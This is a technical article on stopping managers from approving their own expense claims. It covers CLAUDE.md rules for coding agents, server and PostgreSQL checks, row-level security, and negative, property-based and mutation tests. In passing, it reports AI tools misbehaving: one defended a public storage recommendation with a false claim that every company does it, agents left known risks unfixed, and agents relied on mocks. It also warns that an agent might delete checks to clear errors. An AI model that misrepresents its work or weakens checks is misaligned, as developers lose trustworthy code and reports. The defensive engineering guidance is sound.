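A prompt usually covers one piece of work. If someone asks for bulk approval six months later, the new request probably won't repeat the rule. Coding agents also read instruction files stored with the project, commonly named `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, and a short entry there can apply to later work:

```text
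## Approvals
- Nobody may approve an item that they submitted, that benefits them, or
  whose content they changed. No role is exempt.
- All code that sets an item's status to "approved" must first call
  can_approve(user, item) on the server and stop if it returns false.
- Every new approval path needs a test in which an otherwise authorized
  user tries to approve their own item.
- Never remove or loosen this check or its tests to fix an error. Ask.
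```

In a separate test on nine older models, Huang and colleagues placed contradictory rules in different locations to see which the agent would follow. Project files tied for first with the system prompt (the developer's general instructions to the model) and the user's request. Descriptions of tools and skills ranked lower. An agent therefore seems about as likely to follow a rule in the project file as one in the prompt, but a user who types "let managers approve everything" may override it. The test used only four pairs of conflicting rules, and only six of the nine models individually matched the overall ranking.

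The hardening skill that Deng and colleagues tested is also a reusable set of instructions, and it cut the reintroduced flaws by more than half. It is therefore reasonable to expect a project file to help somewhat, although the skill contained general security guidance and no approval rule.

A standing file can spread a mistake just as widely. In one application that Deng and colleagues audited, the team wanted to publish an encrypted secret key with the code. They used `CLAUDE.md` to tell the agent to encrypt it with a Caesar cipher, which only shifts each character, and the agent did so. A line such as "administrators can perform any action" could similarly undo the approval rule, so somebody should review changes to the file as carefully as changes to the code.

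Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, loads a file of security rules into every AI coding session in one of its marketing teams. The team keeps versions of the file, reviews it and pairs it with automated checks because an agent can misunderstand or ignore instructions. The team had already seen an AI tool recommend making a storage area public and, when challenged, defend the idea by claiming that every company does it. Thoughtworks describes the file as good practice but doesn't measure its effect.

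### Having the agent ask first

A person who left the rule out because it seemed obvious can still supply it when asked, so the request can tell the agent to ask:

```text
Before writing code, list every action this feature allows. For each
action, ask me which people the code must refuse on a particular item
even though their role permits the action. Wait for my answers.
If you cannot reach me, refuse self-approval and report that choice.
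```

A general instruction to "ask about anything unclear" would probably work less well. An agent may see nothing unclear in "add manager approval", and if it does look for problems, it may raise too many of the wrong ones. In a similar test, Zhao and colleagues had the agent pick the likely weaknesses from a list before it wrote any code. It chose an average of 7.5 types per task, though there was usually only one to find, and it still missed that one in about 39 percent of the cases where its code worked but was insecure. With this extra step, 52.5 percent of its solutions worked and 9.5 percent were secure, both lower than with the general reminder alone. However, the agent was answering its own question, and a person who knows the company's policy would do better.

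Having an agent ask questions could also help when it notices a risk but leaves the code insecure. Deng and colleagues saw this in their experiment and recommend that an unresolved risk block the agent from finishing. An instruction to stop and ask is a weak block, because the agent can ignore it. A required test that fails in the build is stronger, provided the agent cannot edit or skip it.

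## Enforcing the rule on the server and in the database

Whatever the prompt asked for, some part of the finished software has to reject Ben's request. The check can go in the page, the request handler, a function shared by every approval path, and the database. The page is the weakest place, and a careful team will use the other three together.

### A hidden button

Hiding the Approve button when Ben views his own claim spares him an error message, but it doesn't enforce the rule. Ben can still use his browser's developer tools to send the server the same request the button would send.

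Two products had this gap in 2026. In Horilla, an open-source personnel system, the page for approving employees' documents was meant for administrators. According to MITRE's *Horilla's Improper Access Control Allows Employees to Auto-Approve Documents* (2026), an entry in the public CVE list of software vulnerabilities, the server didn't properly check who was calling the approval endpoint, so employees could approve documents they had uploaded themselves. MITRE's *CVE-2026-15641* (2026) describes a similar flaw in Devolutions Server, where users could approve their own access requests by calling the status endpoint directly.

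### The request handler

In the expense service's approve endpoint, the missing check goes right after the role check:

```python
    if user.id in (expense.submitted_by, expense.payee):
        raise HTTPException(403, "SELF_APPROVAL")
```

The server takes `user` from the login session, so Ben can't change it by editing his request. He can no longer approve his own claim through the page or a script, even if Ana filed it for him.

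When someone files a claim, the server must also take `submitted_by` from the session. NVD's *CVE-2026-24035 Detail* (2026) describes a second flaw in the same version of Horilla. The software accepted an employee ID from the browser when someone uploaded a document, so any employee could upload one in a colleague's name. If the expense service did this, Ben could file a supplier's invoice as Ana and approve it as himself, and the comparison would pass because the recorded submitter and approver would be different people.

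Ben can still get past this check with his second login unless the service stores employee numbers in `submitted_by`, `payee` and `approved_by` and compares those. The service can record the login in a separate log.

### One function for every status change

Checking permissions on the approve endpoint is not enough if users can also change a report's status through another endpoint. Jha's *CVE-2026-71509* describes this flaw in Dolibarr, an open-source program that small and medium-sized companies use for accounting and expenses. Jha's company, CodeAnt AI, tested an account that could file expense reports but had no permission to approve them. Dolibarr returned a 403 when the account called the approve endpoint, but it approved the report when the account sent the new status through the general edit endpoint with its own ID as the approver.

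The edit endpoint checked that the user had permission to file reports and that the report belonged to the user or one of their subordinates. The code then copied every field in the request into the record. The same request therefore also approved a subordinate's report, and the two reports, worth 12,000 euros together, appeared in the list of reports to pay. Another request moved a report from draft straight to closed.

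CodeAnt sells security testing, but OSV's *CVE-2026-71509* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes the same flaw. The test account lacked the approver permission, so the result doesn't show whether Dolibarr's proper approve action would stop someone like Ben, who has that permission.

Dolibarr's fix, in version 24.0.0, sends status changes through functions that check the permission for that change. The expense service can do the same by moving the approval code out of the endpoint:

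```python
def approve_expense(db, expense_id, seen_version, user):
    expense = db.get(Expense, expense_id,
                     with_for_update=True, populate_existing=True)
    if expense is None:
        raise HTTPException(404, "NOT_FOUND")
    if "manager" not in user.roles:
        raise HTTPException(403, "NOT_A_MANAGER")
    if user.id in (expense.submitted_by, expense.payee):
        raise HTTPException(403, "SELF_APPROVAL")
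    if expense.status != "pending":
        raise HTTPException(409, "NOT_PENDING")
    if expense.version != seen_version:
        raise HTTPException(409, "CHANGED_SINCE_VIEWED")

    expense.status = "approved"
    expense.approved_by = user.id
    expense.approved_at = datetime.now(timezone.utc)

@app.post("/expenses/{expense_id}/approve")
def approve(expense_id: int, version: int,
            user=Depends(current_user), db=Depends(get_db)):
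    approve_expense(db, expense_id, version, user)
    db.commit()
    return {"status": "approved"}
```

Bulk approval, background jobs and links in emails should all call `approve_expense`. The function could also get its decision from an external policy engine, which a later section covers.

Nothing forces anyone to use the function. A programmer or agent who later adds an endpoint can still write `expense.status = "approved"` there, and only the database can catch that.

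### Changes between the check and the approval

The `version` field and the `with_for_update` option deal with claims that change while someone is approving them. The field is a new column holding a number that goes up whenever the amount, payee or receipt changes.

Suppose Carla presses Approve on Ben's claim for $90. Without a lock, Ben's edit to $900 could go through after the server has read and checked the row but before it saves the approval. The server then saves only the approval fields, so the row ends up approved at $900. The two requests have to arrive within milliseconds of each other, but Ben can keep trying with a script.

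`with_for_update` uses the SQL command `SELECT ... FOR UPDATE` to lock the row when the database reads it. The lock lasts until the end of the transaction, a group of database operations that take effect together or not at all. If Carla's request gets the lock first, Ben's edit waits until the approval is complete, and the service then treats it as an edit to an approved claim. If Ben's edit gets the lock first, Carla's request waits and then reads the new amount.

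A lock doesn't help if Carla opens the claim at 10:00, Ben changes the amount from 90 to 900 dollars at 10:05, and Carla presses Approve at 10:10. Ben's change is already saved, so the server has nothing to wait for and would approve 900 dollars even though Carla's page showed 90. The page therefore sends back the version number of the claim it displayed, and if the row has a newer one, the server refuses the approval and Carla has to look at the claim again.

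A team can also put all the conditions on the claim into a single statement:

```sql
UPDATE expenses
   SET status = 'approved', approved_by = :me, approved_at = now()
 WHERE id = :id AND status = 'pending' AND version = :seen_version
   AND submitted_by <> :me AND payee <> :me;
```

If the statement changes no rows, the server refuses the approval. This approach is shorter and equally safe, but the server needs a second query to find out which condition failed. It still has to check the manager role separately.

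### Constraints and missing values

A `CHECK` constraint is a condition that the database tests whenever anyone inserts or changes a row. Two of them express the rule for expenses:

```sql
ALTER TABLE expenses
  ADD CONSTRAINT approver_not_submitter CHECK (approved_by <> submitted_by),
  ADD CONSTRAINT approver_not_payee     CHECK (approved_by <> payee);
```

Database constraints apply to every write path, including endpoints added later and SQL that an administrator types by hand. However, they can let through a row with a missing value, which SQL marks as NULL. Comparing anything with NULL gives NULL, which is neither true nor false. According to *Constraints* in the PostgreSQL database manual, a `CHECK` constraint accepts a row if its condition is true or NULL.

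| `status` | `submitted_by` | `approved_by` | Result of `approved_by <> submitted_by` | Does the database accept the row? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pending | ben | NULL | NULL | Yes, rightly |
| approved | ben | carla | true | Yes, rightly |
| approved | ben | ben | false | No |
| approved | ben | NULL | NULL | Yes, wrongly |
| approved | NULL | ben | NULL | Yes, wrongly |

The first row shows why a team can't simply forbid an empty `approved_by`, since a pending claim has no approver yet. Another constraint has to require an approver once the claim is no longer pending, and the other columns must always have a value:

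```sql
ALTER TABLE expenses
  ALTER COLUMN status       SET NOT NULL,
  ALTER COLUMN submitted_by SET NOT NULL,
  ALTER COLUMN payee        SET NOT NULL,
  ADD CONSTRAINT approval_has_approver
    CHECK (status = 'pending' OR approved_by IS NOT NULL);
```

This also covers a "paid" status if the service later adds one. A status that needs no approver, such as "rejected", has to be added to the condition.

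`NOT NULL` on `status` is easy to forget. Without it, a row where both `status` and `approved_by` are NULL gets in, because the last condition is "NULL or false", which is NULL. A user of PostgreSQL's mailing list reported a similar problem under the heading "Check constraints do not seem to be working!!!" The condition there joined two tests with "and". Tomas Vondra explained in reply that when the first test gave NULL and the second gave true, the whole condition was NULL and the database accepted the row.

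SQL's `IS DISTINCT FROM` operator doesn't work here. It never returns NULL and treats an empty approver as different from Ben, so it returns true and accepts an approved claim that has no approver.

The new constraint can block the deletion of a user's account. Databases can be set to empty every field that refers to a deleted row, so deleting Carla's account would otherwise erase her name from the claims she approved. The constraint makes that deletion fail, so the company should deactivate accounts instead.

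A `CHECK` constraint can use only values in the row that is changing, so it can't look up an employee number in the users table. This is another reason to store those numbers in the claim. According to the PostgreSQL documentation, a condition that reads other tables may seem to work in simple tests, but the database won't recheck it when those tables change. Adding a constraint also fails if existing rows violate it, so a team that already has self-approved claims will discover the problem at this point.

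The constraints compare two user IDs in the same row, but they can't establish that Carla pressed the button. If Ben can write her ID into `approved_by`, his claim satisfies all of them.

### Why RapidDev's remedy fails

RapidDev's Lovable tutorial fixes self-approval by comparing the approver field with the submitter. The tutorial's app stores its data in Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases. In such apps, browser code often reads and writes the database directly, so there may be no approve endpoint to correct. Security depends on row-level security, a PostgreSQL feature that tests each row a user tries to read or change.

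The tests are called policies. According to PostgreSQL's *CREATE POLICY*, a policy for updates can have two parts. `USING` tests the row before the change, and `WITH CHECK` tests the row after it. Unlike a `CHECK` constraint, both reject a row when the result is NULL.

RapidDev recommends adding `approved_by != expenses.user_id`, where `user_id` is the submitter, to the update policy and to the query that lists claims awaiting approval. It doesn't say which part of the policy should contain the comparison. The table shows what would happen if it were placed in each part, assuming the rest of the policy lets managers update any claim, as in RapidDev's prompt.

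| Location of the comparison | Ben approves his own claim | Ben approves it but writes Carla's ID | Carla approves Ben's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| `USING` | Nothing happens | Nothing happens | Nothing happens |
| `WITH CHECK` | Refused | Accepted | Accepted |

The comparison blocks everyone if it is placed in `USING`. A claim awaiting approval has no approver, so the comparison returns NULL and the database skips the row without reporting an error. The same comparison in the list query gives every manager an empty list. A builder who sees this may well tell the agent to delete the check.

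The comparison in `WITH CHECK` stops Ben only if he uses the page as intended, because the browser supplies `approved_by`. He can change his ID to Carla's before sending the request, and the database then compares Carla's ID with Ben's and accepts the update. This is arguably worse than the original flaw, because the record now names a colleague who never saw the claim.

Ordinary employees can also get around the remedy, because it applies only to updates. The prompt lets them insert their own claims, and the form sends each claim's status along with the other fields. Unless Lovable adds a restriction that isn't in the prompt, Ana can insert a claim that is already approved and has Carla's ID on it.

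Ana could also approve her own claim while it is still a draft. Employees may update their own drafts, and submitting a draft changes its status, so the policy can't require the status to stay the same. If it checks only that the claim still belongs to Ana, she can change the status directly from "draft" to "approved". Banning self-approval in the managers' policy wouldn't prevent this, because PostgreSQL combines ordinary policies with "or", which means an update needs only one of them to allow it.

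### A policy based on the logged-in user

The policy has to compare the submitter with the person who is logged in, and it has to require that `approved_by` be that same person. Supabase provides the function `auth.uid()`, which returns the logged-in user's ID. For the expense table, the permissions and policies could be:

```sql
REVOKE ALL ON expenses FROM anon, authenticated;
GRANT SELECT ON expenses TO authenticated;
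GRANT INSERT (submitted_by, payee, amount, receipt) ON expenses TO authenticated;
GRANT UPDATE (status, approved_by) ON expenses TO authenticated;

ALTER TABLE expenses ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY read_claims ON expenses FOR SELECT TO authenticated
  USING (submitted_by = (SELECT auth.uid())
         OR payee = (SELECT auth.uid())
         OR (SELECT private.is_manager()));

CREATE POLICY submit_claims ON expenses FOR INSERT TO authenticated
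  WITH CHECK (submitted_by = (SELECT auth.uid())
              AND status = 'pending' AND approved_by IS NULL);

CREATE POLICY managers_approve ON expenses FOR UPDATE TO authenticated
  USING ((SELECT private.is_manager()));

CREATE POLICY no_self_approval ON expenses AS RESTRICTIVE
  FOR UPDATE TO authenticated
  USING (status = 'pending'
         AND submitted_by <> (SELECT auth.uid())
         AND payee <> (SELECT auth.uid()))
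  WITH CHECK (status = 'approved'
              AND approved_by = (SELECT auth.uid()));
```

The code assumes that the table has a `receipt` column, that `status` defaults to "pending", and that a function called `private.is_manager()` already exists to look up the user's role. The function should not read the role from `user_metadata`, Supabase's name for profile data, because users can edit that data and could make themselves managers.

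The last policy is `RESTRICTIVE` so that a policy somebody adds later can't cancel the ban. An update has to satisfy every restrictive policy and at least one ordinary policy.

If Ben tries to approve his own claim, `USING` hides the row from the update, whichever ID he writes as the approver. If he tries to approve Ana's claim in Carla's name, `WITH CHECK` rejects the update. Supabase's *Row Level Security* notes that a `WITH CHECK` violation raises an error, whereas a row that `USING` filters out doesn't match. Because Ben's attempt to approve his own claim raises no error, the app has to check whether the update changed anything, or it may tell him that the claim is approved when it isn't.

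The `GRANT` lines limit which columns a browser can write. Without them, a manager could change the amount and approve the claim in the same update. The policy wouldn't block this, because `USING` checks only the old row and `WITH CHECK` only the new one. Under these grants, submitters have to make corrections through a function on the server.

The policy reads the submitter and payee from the claim itself, which is safer than reading them from another table. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* gives an example in which an administrator lowers a user's access level and changes a secret row in a single transaction, while the user's request for that row waits for the transaction to end. The request then returns the new secret, because the database fetches the latest version of the row but checks it against the user's old access level, which is in a different table. If the expense service kept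 its list of excluded people in a separate table, someone added to the list while their approval was waiting could still have it accepted.

These policies don't transfer directly to the Python service, where the server uses one database login for all its users. The server would have to pass the user's ID to the database in each transaction, and the policies would read that ID instead of `auth.uid()`. The login also must not own the table unless `FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY` is on, because owners otherwise bypass the policies. This affects any server that uses the same login to create its tables and to run the app.

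### Other ways to get a claim approved

The table lists requests that a service might accept even if its approve endpoint is correct. Claim 41 is Ben's claim for 900 dollars, claim 40 is Ana's, and 52 is a supplier's invoice that Ben entered. Each request is also worth testing, and the next section covers those tests.

| Path | Request | Result without a fix | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claim | `POST /expenses` with `"status": "approved", "approved_by": "carla"` | The claim starts out approved | Set the status and submitter on the server and ignore what the browser sends |
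| General edit | `PATCH /expenses/41` with the same two fields | Ben's claim is approved in Carla's name | Accept only a fixed list of fields, without status or approver |
| Bulk approval | `POST /expenses/approve-bulk` with `"ids": [40, 41]` | Ben approves his own claim along with Ana's | Call `approve_expense` for each claim |
| Changed submitter | `PATCH /expenses/52` with `"submitted_by": "ana"`, then a normal approval | The check compares Ben with Ana | Never let `submitted_by` change |
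| Later edit | `PATCH /expenses/41` with `"amount": 9000` after Carla has approved it | Carla's approval now covers 9,000 dollars | Clear the approval and return the claim to pending |
| Import | A spreadsheet row with `ben, 900, approved, carla` | The claim arrives approved | Import every claim as pending |
| Service credentials | A background job sets claim 41 to approved | Row-level security doesn't apply | Pass the real user to `approve_expense` |

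Several of these fixes depend on comparing a row before and after a change. A trigger, a function that the database runs on every insert or update, can do that. It also works for requests that bypass row-level security:

```sql
ALTER TABLE expenses ADD COLUMN version integer NOT NULL DEFAULT 1;

CREATE FUNCTION guard_expense() RETURNS trigger LANGUAGE plpgsql AS $$
BEGIN
  IF TG_OP = 'INSERT' THEN
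    IF NEW.status <> 'pending' OR NEW.approved_by IS NOT NULL THEN
      RAISE EXCEPTION 'A new claim must be pending';
    END IF;
    RETURN NEW;
  END IF;

  IF NEW.submitted_by IS DISTINCT FROM OLD.submitted_by THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'The submitter cannot change';
  END IF;

  IF (NEW.amount, NEW.payee, NEW.receipt)
     IS DISTINCT FROM (OLD.amount, OLD.payee, OLD.receipt) THEN
    IF OLD.status = 'paid' THEN
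      RAISE EXCEPTION 'A paid claim cannot change';
    END IF;
    NEW.version     := OLD.version + 1;
    NEW.status      := 'pending';
    NEW.approved_by := NULL;
    NEW.approved_at := NULL;
  ELSIF NEW.status = 'approved' AND OLD.status = 'pending' THEN
    NEW.approved_at := now();
  END IF;
  RETURN NEW;
END $$;

CREATE TRIGGER guard_expense BEFORE INSERT OR UPDATE ON expenses
  FOR EACH ROW EXECUTE FUNCTION guard_expense();
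```

If Ben raises the amount after Carla's approval, the trigger removes the approval. If a manager changes the amount and approves the claim in one request, the claim stays pending. The trigger doesn't record who made an edit, so the server should let only the submitter edit a claim. Otherwise, Carla could change the amount and then approve it.

The trigger can't detect a false approver name. If the general edit endpoint accepts `status` and `approved_by`, Ben can still approve claim 41 as Carla. The update will pass the trigger and the constraints, and the row will look valid. A stricter design revokes the server login's permission to update those two columns and lets only a database function write them, so an endpoint that tries to update them directly fails with an error. This takes more work and may be excessive for a company with one small app, but it suits a system that several teams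 or agents keep extending.

If the code handles a bulk approval of forty claims in a single `UPDATE` and one is Ben's own, the constraints make the database reject all forty. Calling `approve_expense` for each claim in its own transaction avoids this, and the page can then show Ben which claim he couldn't approve.

When a company imports old claims from another system, the trigger and constraints will reject them because they are already approved, some perhaps by their own submitters. Putting these claims in a separate archive table is safer than switching off the trigger and constraints for the day, because nobody has to remember to switch them on again. The trigger doesn't affect restoring a backup, since PostgreSQL's standard backup tool reinstalls triggers only after it has loaded the data.

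Service credentials are the easiest of these paths to overlook because the policies appear to be in place. According to Supabase's documentation, a secret key bypasses row-level security unless the request also carries a user's access token. RapidDev's tutorial gives such a key to the server function that checks spending limits. This is harmless there because the function only reads the limits, but an agent that later adds approval by email could easily copy the setup. The approval function should send the user's own token so that the policies apply.

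Some jobs, such as one that processes approvals overnight, have no logged-in user. In these jobs, the function has to determine who approved each claim and apply the check itself. The constraints still reject a row in which Ben approves his own claim, but they will accept any other name the job supplies.

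## Testing the rule with negative tests and property checks

The obvious test of an approval feature has Ana submit a claim and Ben approve it:

```python
def test_manager_approves_claim(client, db):
    claim = submit(client, "ana", payee="ana", amount=90)
    response = approve(client, "ben", claim)
    assert response.status_code == 200
    assert stored_row(db, claim)["status"] == "approved"
```

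The helpers `submit` and `approve` log in as the named user and send the request, and `stored_row` reads the claim back from the database as a dictionary. Ana and Ben are different people, so this test passes on both the original endpoint and the corrected one and, like ordinary use, doesn't expose the gap.

Code coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests run, doesn't reveal the gap either. Adding one test for each of the original endpoint's three refusals is enough for the tests to run every line of it, and the missing comparison doesn't lower the score because coverage counts only lines that exist. ploeh blog's *critiquing tests* (2026) treats high coverage as a minimum requirement for model-written tests but a weak measure of their quality. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found at least a moderate link between coverage and the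 number of bugs detected, but the models had written those tests from bug-free code.

### A request the server must refuse

A negative test checks that the software refuses something. For self-approval, Ben submits a claim and then tries to approve it:

```python
def test_manager_cannot_approve_own_claim(client, db):
    claim = submit(client, "ben", payee="ben", amount=900)
    before = stored_row(db, claim)

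    response = approve(client, "ben", claim)
    assert response.status_code == 403
    assert response.json()["detail"] == "SELF_APPROVAL"
    assert stored_row(db, claim) == before

    assert approve(client, "carla", claim).status_code == 200
```

Ben has to be a manager in this test. If Ana tried to approve her own claim instead, both versions would refuse her because she isn't a manager, so the test wouldn't show whether either one blocks self-approval.

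| Test | Original service | Corrected service |
|---|---|---|
| Ana submits, Ben approves; expects success | Passes | Passes |
| Ana submits and tries to approve; expects 403 | Passes | Passes |
| Ben submits and tries to approve; expects 403 and `SELF_APPROVAL` | Fails | Passes |

The middle row shows what *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) calls a vacuous pass, where a check reports success without examining what it was meant to examine. Hill wrote a program that verifies bundles of evidence, and one of its test scripts counted every abnormal exit as a correct refusal. A test that accepts any 403 makes the same mistake. Checking the error code mostly prevents this, and Carla's successful approval at the end shows that the claim was ready for approval all along.

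The comparison of stored rows catches an approval that the server saved despite the error, but only if `stored_row` returns a fresh copy each time. If it returned the live database object, `before` would change along with the claim and the comparison would always succeed. In a service that pays claims automatically, the test should also check that Ben's attempt didn't create a payment. *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026) uses similar security tests. They check that the request is denied and has no unsafe side effects, and before sending a malicious payload, they confirm that the request reaches the code under test.

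These tests need a real PostgreSQL database with the same constraints and triggers as the live one. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that coding agents rely heavily on mocks, which are stand-ins for real components. A mocked database accepts whatever the test's author configured it to accept, so it can't show whether the constraints work.

### The same test on every path

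Each of the other write paths needs its own test. These tests need to check mainly the stored claim, because a server may reasonably ignore a forged status and save the claim as pending instead of returning an error.

| Path | Attempt | Claim afterwards | Request that must still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve endpoint | Ben approves a claim that Ana filed for him | Unchanged | Carla approves it |
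| Approve endpoint | Ben approves a claim that he filed for Ana | Unchanged | Carla approves it |
| New claim | Ben sends an approved status and Carla's ID | Pending with no approver, or no claim at all | Ben files it without those fields |
| General edit | Ben sends the same two fields for his pending claim | Pending, no approver | Ben corrects the description |
| Bulk approval | Ben approves Ana's claim and his own together | His is unchanged | Ben's approval of Ana's claim |
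| Edit after approval | Ben raises an approved claim from 90 to 900 dollars | Pending, no approver | Carla approves 900 dollars |
| Outdated page | Carla approves 90 dollars after Ben has changed it to 900 | Pending at 900 dollars | Carla reloads the page and approves |
| Import | Ben imports a row that names Carla as approver | Pending, no approver | Carla approves the imported claim |
| Overnight job | The job processes Ben's approval of his own claim | Unchanged | The job processes Carla's approval |
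| Direct SQL | An update names Ben as approver of his own claim | Unchanged | The same update with Carla's ID |

Several rows are worth repeating with an administrator in Ben's place, since programmers often exempt administrators from checks.

This table will go out of date when somebody adds an endpoint. FastAPI, the web framework in these examples, keeps a list of its routes, so a test can compare that list with the one the team last reviewed:

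```python
def test_write_routes_are_reviewed():
    found = {(method, route.path)
             for route in app.routes if isinstance(route, APIRoute)
             for method in route.methods - {"GET"}}
    assert found == REVIEWED_ROUTES
```

If an agent adds `POST /expenses/quick-approve`, this test fails until someone adds the route to the reviewed list. Ideally, that person also adds a row to the table. The test doesn't detect new background jobs or scripts.

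### Random sequences of requests

Some faults appear only when several steps happen in a particular order, and nobody will think of every order. In property-based testing, the programmer states a property that should always hold, and a library generates inputs to try to break it. Hypothesis, a Python library for this, can also generate sequences of actions. According to Hypothesis' *Stateful tests*, the programmer defines the actions as rules, and the library combines them and can check an invariant after every step.

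For the expense service, the actions could be submitting, importing, editing, delegating and approving, plus an attempt to forge an approval through the edit endpoint:

```python
MANAGERS = {"ben", "carla", "dora"}
people = st.sampled_from(["ana", "ben", "carla", "dora"])
amounts = st.integers(1, 5000)

class Approvals(RuleBasedStateMachine):
    claims = Bundle("claims")

    def __init__(self):
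        super().__init__()
        self.api = fresh_service()  # empty database, four accounts
        self.excluded = {}          # claim: people who must not approve it
        self.approvals = {}         # claim: (people who approved, amount)

    @rule(target=claims, maker=people, payee=people, amount=amounts)
    def submit(self, maker, payee, amount):
        claim = self.api.submit(maker, payee, amount)
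        self.excluded[claim] = {maker, payee}
        return claim

    @rule(target=claims, user=people, payee=people, amount=amounts,
          approver=people)
    def import_approved(self, user, payee, amount, approver):
        claim = self.api.import_row(user, payee, amount, "approved", approver)
        self.excluded[claim] = {user, payee}
        return claim

    @rule(claim=claims, user=people, amount=amounts)
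    def edit(self, claim, user, amount):
        if self.api.edit(user, claim, amount=amount):
            self.excluded[claim].add(user)

    @rule(claim=claims, user=people, name=people)
    def forge(self, claim, user, name):
        self.api.edit(user, claim, status="approved", approved_by=name)

    @rule(owner=people, deputy=people)
    def delegate(self, owner, deputy):
        self.api.delegate(owner, deputy)

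    @rule(claim=claims, user=people, acting_for=people)
    def approve(self, claim, user, acting_for):
        row = self.api.row(claim)
        if self.api.approve(user, claim, acting_for):
            self.approvals[claim] = ({user, acting_for}, row.amount)
        elif row.status == "pending" and user == acting_for:
            assert user not in MANAGERS or user in self.excluded[claim]

    @invariant()
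    def no_self_approval(self):
        for row in self.api.rows():
            if row.status != "pending":
                who, amount = self.approvals.get(row.id, (set(), None))
                assert row.approved_by in who
                assert not who & self.excluded[row.id]
                assert row.amount == amount

TestApprovals = Approvals.TestCase
```

The code assumes that the import records whoever ran it as the submitter and that only submitters may edit claims. A bundle is a collection of values that later rules can reuse, so `approve` acts on claims that `submit` or `import_approved` created earlier in the same sequence.

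The test keeps its own record of who sent each approval because a forged row can look valid in the database. If Ben forges Carla's approval, the invariant fails because the test has no record of her approving the claim. The test also records the approved amount to catch later edits. If Carla approves a claim for 90 dollars, Ben changes it to 900, and the service leaves it approved, the last assertion fails.

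The `elif` branch checks that an eligible manager's approval succeeds, because a service that refused every approval would still satisfy the invariant.

When a sequence fails, Hypothesis looks for a shorter one that fails too and prints it as code. For a service with the original endpoint, the report might read:

```
state = Approvals()
var1 = state.submit(amount=1, maker='ana', payee='ben')
state.approve(acting_for='ben', claim=var1, user='ben')
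state.teardown()
```

A developer can copy these lines into an ordinary test and keep it after fixing the bug.

### Drawing users from a small pool

Random testing finds self-approval only if it happens to pick the same person twice. If a test draws the maker and the checker independently and uniformly from n users, one trial pairs a person with themselves with probability 1/n. The probability that this happens at least once in 100 trials is

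```
1 − (1 − 1/n)^100
```

| Users in the pool | One trial | 100 trials | Trials needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | almost 100% | 17 |
| 20 | 5% | 99.4% | 90 |
| 100 | 1% | 63.4% | 459 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 4,603 |

A hundred trials is realistic because it is Hypothesis' default (*Configuring test settings*). With that many trials, a test that copies the company's staff list of 1,000 people would miss the flaw about nine times in ten.

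These figures are optimistic, because the person also has to be a manager. If m of the n users are managers, the probability per trial is m/n². With 20 users and two managers, the probability is 0.5 percent, and 100 trials find the flaw only 39 percent of the time. The pool of four above has three managers, so the probability is 3/16, or about 19 percent per trial.

Hypothesis doesn't draw values uniformly. Its *Domain and distribution* explains that the library sometimes copies one part of an input into another, because some bugs appear only when two fields have the same value. That should make a match more likely in a large pool, though it's hard to predict by how much.

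The same page advises against narrow inputs, since they can exclude the values that trigger a bug. This is good advice for amounts, but it matters less for people, because the important thing is how they relate to a claim, and four people can cover all the relevant relations. Their IDs should still look like real ones. In standard Python, a check that compares whole-number IDs with `is` instead of `==` can work for IDs up to 256 and fail above that, so a pool with IDs 1 to 4 would never reveal the bug.

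With four people there are only 16 pairs of maker and checker, so a team can test all of them for a plain submission and approval. Hypothesis can stop early once it has tried every possible input. Random search is worth running for the longer sequences.

### Deleting the check on purpose

A passing negative test is more convincing if someone has seen it fail. Mutation testing means deliberately changing the code and checking whether any tests fail on the changed version, called a mutant. The idea is old in access control. *Mutation Analysis for Security* (2013) includes a mutation that turns a prohibition into a permission, and puts one error in each mutant.

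Deleting the self-approval comparison is the obvious mutant, but smaller changes show more about the tests:

| Change to the corrected service | Test that should fail |
|---|---|
| Delete the whole comparison | Ben approves a claim that he filed for himself |
| Compare only with the submitter | Ben approves a claim that Ana filed for him |
| Compare only with the payee | Ben approves a claim that he filed for Ana |
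| Exempt administrators | A manager who is also an administrator approves her own claim |
| Save the approval before comparing | Any test that checks the stored row |
| Drop the `approver_not_submitter` constraint | A direct SQL update names Ben as approver of a claim he filed for Ana |

The negative test shown earlier misses the second and third mutants. Ben is both submitter and payee in that test, so either half of the comparison is enough to refuse him.

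Either layer can also hide a fault in the other. If someone deletes the comparison in `approve_expense`, the database constraint still stops Ben, and a test that checks only for an unchanged row will pass. The negative test checks for `SELF_APPROVAL`, so it fails and alerts the team that one of its two defences is gone.

Hill tried this on every refusal in the evidence verifier, deleting them one at a time. For 75 of the 112 refusals, no test failed. Fixing the four forgeries that Hill had found by hand, and adding tests for those fixes, didn't change the number of original refusals under test, which stayed at 37. Writing a test for each remaining refusal brought the total to 112 of 119. This is one person's measurement of one program, but the exercise takes little work to repeat. `approve_expense` contains five refusals, the trigger three, and the table three named constraints, so a complete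 round needs 11 mutants.

It is worth confirming that each mutant actually ran, because Hill's own measuring tools reported success seven times while measuring nothing, once with a perfect score.

Mutation testing doesn't detect a missing check, because there is no check to delete. The original endpoint could score 100 percent with its three refusals and still let Ben approve his own claim. In one of Hill's four forgeries, the verifier likewise lacked a refusal it needed.

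Meta avoids some of this by starting from a particular concern. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes a language model that writes privacy-related faults the existing tests miss, then writes tests to catch them. The system produced 9,095 mutants and 571 tests from 10,795 classes of Android code. A team could similarly ask a model for ways its approval code might let people approve their own items. The faults should be realistic, because crude ones make the tests look better than they are. In Sun and colleagues' *SWE-Mutation* (2026), model-written tests detected 71.04 percent of conventional mutants on average and 39.81 percent of more realistic ones.

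### Tests by the model that wrote the code

Many teams will have the coding agent write these tests too. More tests should help, because agents often skip requirements that no test checks, but a model that has just left the rule out of the code may also leave it out of the tests.

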